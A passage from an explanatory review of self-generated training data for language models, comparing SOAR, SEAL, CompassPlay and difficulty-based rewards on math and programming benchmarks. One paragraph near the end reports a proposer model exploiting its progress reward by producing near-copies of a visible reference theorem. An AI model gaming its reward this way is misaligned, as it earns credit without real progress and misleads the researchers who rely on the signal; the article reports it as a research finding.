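| Also 128 problems from SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Also the sets that led to promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Also 128 real problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Also all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

SOAR's problems roughly doubled the success rate that students reached by training on MATH's hard problems alone. The students were still weak, since the promotion sets raised their single-attempt success rate from 0.5 to only 1.7 percent.

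The untrained model could score 7.5 percent on problems it had failed 128 times because, as Sundaram and colleagues explain, failing that often doesn't mean it can never succeed. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts, it has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, and an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new attempts. SOAR therefore made rare successes more common, which is a smaller achievement than teaching the model to solve problems it had no chance of solving before.

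The most important control for SEAL's purposes is a teacher without reinforcement learning. In the paper's learning curves, problems from this untrained teacher sometimes helped students as much as those from the trained one, but less reliably, and on OlympiadBench the two teachers' curves largely overlapped. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more dependable at something it could already do, at least for the kind of problem it was trained on.

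Students trained with 128 real MATH problems outperformed SOAR's students on MATH and nearly matched them on HARP. Someone who already has suitable problems would therefore have little reason to train a teacher.

The method is also sensitive to how the teacher writes problems. In one variant, the teacher wrote each question first and its answer in a separate step. Students given 128 of these problems solved 8.0 percent of problems on MATH, fewer than students given no synthetic problems.

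### Cost and reuse

One SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. That is 64 to 80 times as much GPU time as SEAL's two rounds on passages. The run trained 3,200 students over 200 outer steps. Training each student took at least 30 times as much GPU time as one of SEAL's fine-tunes, probably because the student had to write 32 attempts at every practice problem.

Sundaram and colleagues argue that extra compute doesn't explain the gains, because students that made four times as many attempts at the hard problems reached only 12.4 percent. But training a fresh student takes about 96 GPU-hours, so four times that is only about a quarter of the compute in a SOAR run, and a fully matched control would need more. Longer training probably wouldn't help, since students trained only on the hard problems got worse late in training.

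The problems can be reused, so they don't have to be generated again for each student. Fresh students trained on the promotion sets did slightly better than the promoted students themselves, so the benefit didn't depend on one lucky training run. The sets also helped on OlympiadBench, which had played no part in the teacher's reward. Students solved 10.6 percent of that benchmark with the sets from MATH and 12.0 percent with those from HARP, compared with 6.9 percent without them. However, every student was a copy of the same Llama model, so SOAR doesn't show that the problems can help a different model.

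### Measured progress and present difficulty

One way to adapt training data with less compute is to look at what the student currently finds difficult. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies several versions of this approach. In the simplest, the student answers a set of questions, and the system picks the 1,000 answers to which the student assigned the lowest probability. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, usually writes a new question and answer based on each one. The student then trains again from its original weights on all the synthetic data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

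Generating synthetic examples in each cycle worked better than generating the same number in advance. Choosing examples by the student's uncertainty also worked at least as well as having a large model judge the student's answers. The student is updated in every cycle, but its improvement isn't used to train the writer or to judge the examples, which are chosen only by the student's current uncertainty.

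Suppose a student solves 2 percent of some hard calculus problems, and three sets of practice problems are available.

| Practice set | Solved now | Reward for difficulty | Hard problems solved after training | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short calculus exercises | 50% | 0.50 | 4% | +0.02 |
| Long multiplications | 50% | 0.50 | 2% | 0 |
| Vague questions with arbitrary answers | 50% | 0.50 | 1% | −0.01 |

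The three sets are equally difficult, so a reward for difficulty gives them the same score. The post-update score also depends on whether the student can learn from the problems, whether what it learns helps with the target task, and whether it does any damage.

Systems that reward difficulty therefore need other protections. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a problem generator's prompt until the student answers incorrectly. It adds rules on length and structure because a badly written problem is also hard to solve.

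SOAR's three comparison teachers received a widely used reward for difficulty. If the student solves a problem in a fraction s of 32 attempts, the reward is 1 − s, or 0 if it never succeeds. Students taught this way solved 14.1 percent of the MATH test problems, compared with 19.1 percent for students of SOAR's own teacher. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 3.7 points, respectively. One of the three comparison teachers produced problems that barely helped. If its students scored about 9.6 percent, like those trained on hard problems alone, the other two teachers' students averaged about 16 percent, and nearly half of the 5-point gap would come from that one teacher. The main advantage of rewarding student progress may be that it makes such failures less likely.

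The failure seems to involve a loss of variety. The group estimated how many distinct ideas a set of 128 problems contained, and got 35 for the untrained teacher, 32 and 35 for SOAR's teachers on MATH and HARP, and 11 for the teachers rewarded for difficulty. Sixty-four near-copies of one suitably hard problem would all earn a high difficulty reward, but a student would probably learn less from them than from 64 different problems.

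Problems from SOAR's teachers were more useful than those from teachers rewarded for difficulty, even though fewer of them had correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers correct for 37 percent of SOAR's problems, compared with 55 percent of the others.

Other studies suggest that difficulty is an unreliable guide. *Absolute Zero* (AZR, 2025) trains one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changed AZR's reward to favor tasks that the model solves half the time, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared AZR's usual difficulty reward with no reward for proposing tasks. The reward raised average accuracy on programming tests from 55.0 to 56.9 percent but made almost no difference on math (47.7 percent compared with 48.0). The version without a reward was run only once.

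*CompassPlay* estimates progress rather than measuring it directly. It rewards a task if a training step on the task's solution would move the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as a step on reference solutions. This raised accuracy to 58.4 percent on programming and 50.4 percent on math. The gain over the difficulty reward is clear for programming but only about 1.5 standard errors for math.

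The proposer can also exploit the estimate. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference. By the 75th iteration, 96 percent of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem. SOAR and SEAL avoid this shortcut by hiding the test from the writer.

The paper also includes an outside reimplementation of SOAR that changes the original recipe in several ways. It used 109 GPU-hours for 20 outer steps, while CompassPlay used 95 for 200 steps and reached higher accuracy. The comparison shows how much compute it takes to measure a student's progress, but 20 steps is a weak test of how well SOAR can eventually work. In the one training run that Sundaram and colleagues describe in detail, the first promotion came only at step 27.

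### What this means for a model that edits itself

SOAR's results make it less likely that post-update scores are inherently too noisy for policy-gradient methods, which SEAL's developers had found unstable. SOAR trained its teacher on such scores for up to 200 steps, and this worked even though all 64 problems in a set shared one reward. But SOAR also tested each student on 64 questions instead of about five, averaged four runs and kept the student separate from the teacher. Any of these differences could explain why its training worked.

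The results also suggest that a model can become better at writing training material without becoming better at the task. SOAR's trained teacher solved no more of the hard MATH problems than the original model did, but fresh students trained on its material improved.

SOAR's tolerance of wrong answers probably doesn't carry over to SEAL's passages. SOAR's student attempts each problem and gets a reward if its answer matches the teacher's. It never imitates the teacher's text, so a wrong answer from the teacher has little effect if the student never produces it. SEAL instead fine-tunes its model to imitate the passages, including any false statements in them.

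None of these experiments compares a shared model with a separate teacher and student on the same task. A small change to SEAL would allow that comparison. In SEAL's first round, the writer and the learner both have the original weights, so it already follows the teacher-student design. In the second round, researchers could score the new self-edits on copies of the original model instead of the updated one, still running 750 fine-tunes. They could then test the finished writer's lists on the original model too. If accuracy still reached about 47 percent, SEAL's gain wouldn't depend on the writer and learner sharing weights.
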